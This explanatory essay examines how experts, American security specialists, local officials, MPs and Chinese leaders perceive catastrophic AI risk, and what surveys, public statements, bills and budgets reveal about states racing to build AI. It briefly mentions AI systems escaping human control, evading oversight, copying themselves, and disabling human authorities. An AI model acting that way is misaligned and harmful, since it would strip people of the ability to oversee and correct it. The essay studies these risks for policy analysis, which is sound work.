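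Some forecasts have already proved wrong, mostly because AI improved faster than expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

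Researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts for AI milestones earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also been surveyed in 2016. They expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

These mistakes do not show that the people who made them have underestimated the danger. A researcher who was sure that human-level AI would be catastrophic should become more worried when it looks closer. Another might see that systems have passed many milestones without a catastrophe and conclude that AI becomes dangerous only at a higher level of capability than people thought. The superforecasters were further off than the experts about the Olympiad, which is a reason to give their reassuring estimates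 somewhat less weight, but a poor forecast of a mathematics contest is only weak evidence about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

### Researchers in China

The United States and China are the leading rivals, and the 2016 AI Impacts survey offers a rough comparison of how their researchers see the danger. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

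This comparison is weak evidence about China today. It covers all of Asia and groups people by where they studied, although a researcher who studied in Beijing may have been working in California. The answers are a decade old and predate nearly all the systems the two countries now compete over. They also concern when powerful AI will arrive, and the superforecasters show that people can expect it early without fearing it more.

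The later AI Impacts surveys include Chinese researchers who publish at the same international venues. This makes the questions comparable, but the surveys may miss engineers at companies such as DeepSeek and scientists who advise the Chinese government. An American official who assumes that Chinese experts are unworried, or that they secretly share American fears, is therefore guessing. In the RAND game, whether a worried state races can depend on such a guess.

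## What policymakers believe and what their states spend

Researchers know much less about the fears of the people who decide how fast a state develops AI than about those of the people who build it. The best evidence comes from American security specialists. Surveys of other officials are older and ask about milder dangers. Outsiders must infer Chinese leaders' views mostly from official texts.

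### What American security specialists believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents worked or had worked for the American government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) says the respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

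The median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), mistakenly gives 33 per cent as the share of respondents who expected this loss of control.

Respondents were much less worried about mass deaths. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, and 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause one by 2050. The median was therefore below 5 per cent, even though this question covered more years than the one about control. Many respondents must think that people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale. Their answers are hard to compare with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose definition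 of catastrophe requires about eighty times as many deaths.

The survey also came close to measuring a switching point by asking respondents for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Of those who gave both this limit and an estimate of the risk, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their limit. Most respondents also put the risk below 5 per cent. If those who answered both questions resemble the whole sample, these two majorities overlap enough that at least a fifth of respondents had a limit below 5 per cent.

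Someone can consider a risk unacceptable and still prefer to race if China is going to race anyway, so the 61 per cent of American security officials don't necessarily want their country to hold back. Respondents had other fears that could push them towards racing. When they ranked threats to national security, 72 per cent put misuse of AI by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39 per cent for humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. 54 per cent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

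The sample may be more worried than the government as a whole. About 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who see little danger in AI may be less likely to choose that work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. A sample's size has no effect on who agrees to take part, though a retired general and the think tank's head say in the report's foreword that this sample's size guards against bias in either direction. But the survey closed just before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so respondents may be more worried now.

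Many respondents also doubted that the government could judge the danger for itself. One wrote that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation" and depended on industry voices. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive also highlights the government's inability to check what AI laboratories claim. If officials get most of their information from the companies, their beliefs are not independent evidence of the danger, and a government that distrusts the companies has few other sources of information.

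### What local officials and members of parliament believe

The best evidence of how officials' views have changed comes from two surveys of American local officials. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and to another 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

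| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Views changed this much in a year without any AI disaster. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but the obvious explanation is the release of a striking new product. If so, seeing what AI can do may change officials' minds as effectively as an accident would.

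These answers are not estimates of the danger of advanced AI. The question closest to a global catastrophe was about war. In the two years combined, 56 per cent of officials expected AI to make war between great powers more likely by 2050, and about a quarter didn't know. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and none of the officials has any say over whether the United States races.

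In these results, Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed much more about regulation. A change of government could therefore change a country's AI policy even if the new leaders saw the same danger as the old ones.

CivicPulse, the nonprofit that collected the data for Hatz and colleagues, surveyed 1,399 local officials in September and October 2025. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the officials were significantly less interested in using AI than in using simpler digital tools. That result is about using AI to serve residents and doesn't measure how dangerous officials think AI is, so the 2023 survey remains the newest of its kind.

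The most recent poll of members of parliament on AI also seems to date from 2023. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 members of the British House of Commons online between 3 and 31 May. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 44 per cent of them felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27 per cent felt more pessimistic and 29 per cent were unsure. With a sample of that size, each figure could be wrong by about nine percentage points.

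The published results cover topics such as jobs, fairness, credit scores and spam filters, but not catastrophe. They suggest, though, that few MPs felt able to judge the risk of catastrophe. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that only 23 per cent thought they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, and 69 per cent had no confidence in existing regulators' ability to govern it. Britain has held a general election since the survey, so many of those questioned are no longer in Parliament.

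There appears to be no comparable published survey of officials in the European Union's institutions or in China. There also appears to be none of presidents, prime ministers, cabinet ministers or their closest advisers in any of these places, so the private estimates of the few people who would decide whether to race are the least known. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* cites the shortage of research on national security officials as a reason for starting its survey.

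### What British, American and European officials say in public

British ministers acknowledge the danger in careful language. On 14 January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the government was optimistic about AI but that advanced systems "could lead to serious security risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A week later he wrote that the possibility of artificial general intelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament). By March a member of parliament was asking about loss of control, and Narayan replied that "many experts" took the possibility seriously, which leaves open how seriously the government took it (Parallel Parliament).

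Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, is concerned about future AI systems that evade human oversight. Hunt also quotes a December 2025 report in which the government's AI Security Institute warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He concludes that Britain should lead efforts to agree an international pause.

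The UK government has not accepted that conclusion. In September 2026 more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill had little chance without the government's support. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, bills from individual members rarely become law, and the government has also rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies.

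Seventy signatures are a small share of a Parliament with well over 1,300 members, and the signers were not a random sample. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the bill. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post, describes how the group briefs lawmakers directly and gives the public tools for contacting them, so the number of signatures depends partly on how many lawmakers the campaigners reached. It is still informative that seventy politicians were willing to sign on to a ban, an idea that would have seemed eccentric a few years earlier.

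The British bill would also write something like a catastrophe threshold into law. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security by displacing, circumventing or disabling the human authorities. The definition is based on what a system could do rather than how intelligent it is. Nobody could safely find out whether a finished system met it, so the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on its other provisions, which restrict the resources needed to build such a system.

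In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, along with a wider moratorium until the country has safety rules. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties are making proposals in response to concern about control. Legislators who sponsored three state laws on advanced AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). President Trump has far more influence over the race than any of these legislators, and he has mostly dismissed such fears.

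The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most capable systems. But the Act is a compromise between many governments and parliamentarians, so this wording does not show how likely any of them thought these problems were.

### How to read China's official texts

Chinese leaders have also acknowledged the danger in general terms. In November 2023 China was among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also deals with biological hazards and cybersecurity. The grouping suggests that the party thinks AI could cause large-scale harm, but the committee did not specify what kind in that passage.

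The Chinese word in such texts, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". A call for AI *anquan* can be about systems that escape human control, cyberattacks, or chatbots that criticise the party. The intelligence chief's warning about "political security" concerns the last of these. Always translating *anquan* as "safety" makes Chinese officials sound more like Western AI safety researchers than they may be.

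Specialists therefore disagree about how much weight to give these texts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in August 2024 that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. A more sceptical reading is that the party mainly wants to control information at home and influence international rules, and that talk of catastrophic risk serves both aims. The two readings are compatible, since leaders can fear an accident and also see an advantage in saying so.

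Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI will "always remain under human control". If he meant this as a prediction, he sees little danger of losing control, but if he meant it as an instruction, he may see a lot of danger. The magazine is a minor outlet and quotes only part of the sentence, so the original wording matters for deciding which he meant.

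### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

A government can feign concern about AI to win a concession, or deny real concern to avoid a constraint. How much a statement reveals about a government's beliefs depends on what it would have said if it believed something else.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival government is seriously worried about AI. A worried government would call for caution 90 per cent of the time. A sceptical rival that is behind in the race would gain from slowing the leader, so it might make the same call 60 per cent of the time. Hearing the call from a rival that is behind should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to 39 per cent. A sceptical rival that is ahead might call for caution only 10 per cent of the time, so hearing the call from a rival that is ahead should raise the estimate to 79 per cent.

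Chinese calls for caution are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because China trails in AI and would gain if the leader slowed down. American denials are weak evidence too, because a leading state that was worried might still deny it to avoid pressure for a treaty or for costly rules at home. The most informative statements are those that go against the speaker's interests. A few British statements come close, since ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain gain little when their own institute warns of an irreversible loss of control. But security agencies also compete for money, and a frightening new threat helps them argue for it.

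Some policymakers call for action on advanced AI while deliberately taking no position on how dangerous it is. The British politician Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene against unsafe development of superintelligence. He argued that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine, but this does not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

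Officials may also say less in public than they believe. The think tank behind the American survey notes that its respondents agreed anonymously that mandatory regulation was necessary, but that this had not led to broad public calls for it. An official who thinks everyone else is unworried has a reason to keep quiet, and that silence then misleads other officials. The same thing can happen between states, so a worried government could look sceptical to its rival.

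### Exercises in which people play states

Simulations can show how people act on their beliefs when they have to choose. Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, co-hosted a national security workshop that considered five possible AI futures up to 2030. According to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security*, the workshop produced policy recommendations and a summary of the discussion. Participants discussed scenarios rather than competing with one another, so the workshop could not show when officials would race.

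A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising comes closer. Players act as governments and AI companies and decide over several rounds what to develop and whether to cooperate. In 2024 its organisers described patterns from 43 games held over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable. Players kept reaching international agreements but had trouble making them robust. This pattern resembles the coordination games described earlier.

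The game is still weak evidence about real governments. The organisers relied on their own observations and did not run a controlled experiment. They also decided how dangerous AI would be in the game, so the players' choices partly reflect the organisers' beliefs. A more useful game for studying disagreement would give two teams of officials different private briefings about the danger and compare them with teams that received the same briefing.

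### What states spend

Budgets can seem like better evidence of what policymakers believe than their statements, because spending is harder to misrepresent. The table compares early official figures for public AI safety institutes with a large public investment in AI capability from about the same time.

| State and period | Safety institute or its forerunner | Investment in capability |
|---|---|---|
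| Britain, spring 2023 | £100 million in initial funding | About £900 million for a supercomputer and other AI computing |
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$50 million over five years | C$2 billion over five years for AI computing |
| United States, 2024 financial year | Up to $10 million | $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI |

The capability figure is 9 times the safety figure in Britain, 40 times in Canada and 180 times in the United States. These ratios are not a sound basis for ranking the three governments, because each compares different kinds of spending. The American ratio compares funding for a civilian institute with a military budget request. The British taskforce that received the £100 million was also meant to build up the country's own AI capabilities, and scientists would use a national supercomputer for much besides AI. The figures are several years old, and budgets have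 changed since.

The safety column leaves out grants to universities, secret work in defence and intelligence agencies, and everything companies spend. The capability column leaves out even more, since private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI. Neither column shows how much computing power or staff time goes to safety. The comparison is harder still for China and the European Union, because China's counterpart to these institutes is a network of existing organisations with no comparable public budget, and the EU's AI Office both regulates and promotes AI.

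These governments planned to spend far more on AI capability than on public safety institutes, but this does not show that they saw little danger. In the earlier example, the state with no rival gives up on safety spending if it thinks the money will not work. A real government might also spend little because it expects companies to pay for their own precautions or cannot hire the engineers it wants.

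Rivalry can also hide the difference between a worried state and a sceptical one. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader whose capability is public can be only as careful as the runner-up allows. If it is ahead by 0.1 and the runner-up considers losing as bad as a disaster, it settles at a safety level of 0.1, whether it is terrified of a disaster or hardly worried at all. (Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same way about losing. Letting them differ is an addition to their model.)

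An observer who saw only the leader's safety spending could not tell whether the leader was worried or sceptical about the danger of advanced AI. The observer would learn more about the runner-up's beliefs than the leader's. To learn what the leader believes, the observer would have to watch how its spending changes when the rivalry eases, for instance after its lead grows or a rival accepts inspections. Only a worried state should then spend much more on safety.

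Large safety budgets can also be misleading evidence of what policymakers believe. A government might fund an institute to attract AI companies, to learn how to use AI in cyberwarfare or to gain a seat at international summits. Canada or Britain might also spend more than a leading state simply because neither has much chance of winning the race and so gives up little by being careful.

### Whether states are becoming more worried

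Roussel and colleagues claim that expert statements, polls and government action all show that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising. In their model, a joint pause becomes stable once that perceived harm passes a threshold.

In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hundreds of researchers and company heads then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Polls that year found that 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction and that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Within months, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results and Britain hosted the Bletchley summit. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form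 a network of safety institutes.

These events show that governments began to treat the danger as a serious subject, but they are much weaker evidence that concern among states has kept rising. Each poll measures the public's concern at one time, not a change in it, and public opinion can differ widely from official opinion. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, reports a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government did.

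The government actions Roussel and colleagues describe also come almost entirely from 2023 and 2024, and some did not last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Within months, Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States had dropped "Safety" from its own. The renaming may not reflect a change in belief, but anyone who treats the founding of these institutes as a sign of rising fear should consider the renaming too. Some of the preprint's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and commissioned some of the polling the preprint cites. That does not make the evidence wrong, but it is a reason to look for contrary evidence.

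This evidence also doesn't show whether the ratio in the model has changed. The model compares the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win, but most of the polls and statements don't cover that benefit, and governments have become more excited about AI as well as more alarmed. If the value of winning has doubled along with the feared harm, the ratio is the same. People may also have come to think a catastrophe is more probable but no worse. In the model, that would raise the assumed 15 per cent risk and leave the harm unchanged, and the earlier table showed that a higher risk does not always favour restraint.

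Newer evidence supports the claim better than the preprint does. The local American officials became much more pessimistic between 2022 and 2023, the bills to ban superintelligence are recent, and most of the security specialists who compared the risk with their own limit thought the risk had already reached it. But only the first of these measures a change in officials' beliefs, and local officials do not control the race. Tkeshelashvili suggests using the 2026 survey as a baseline. Asking similar people the same questions in a year or two would test the claim for the United States, though researchers would still have to guess what China's leaders believe.
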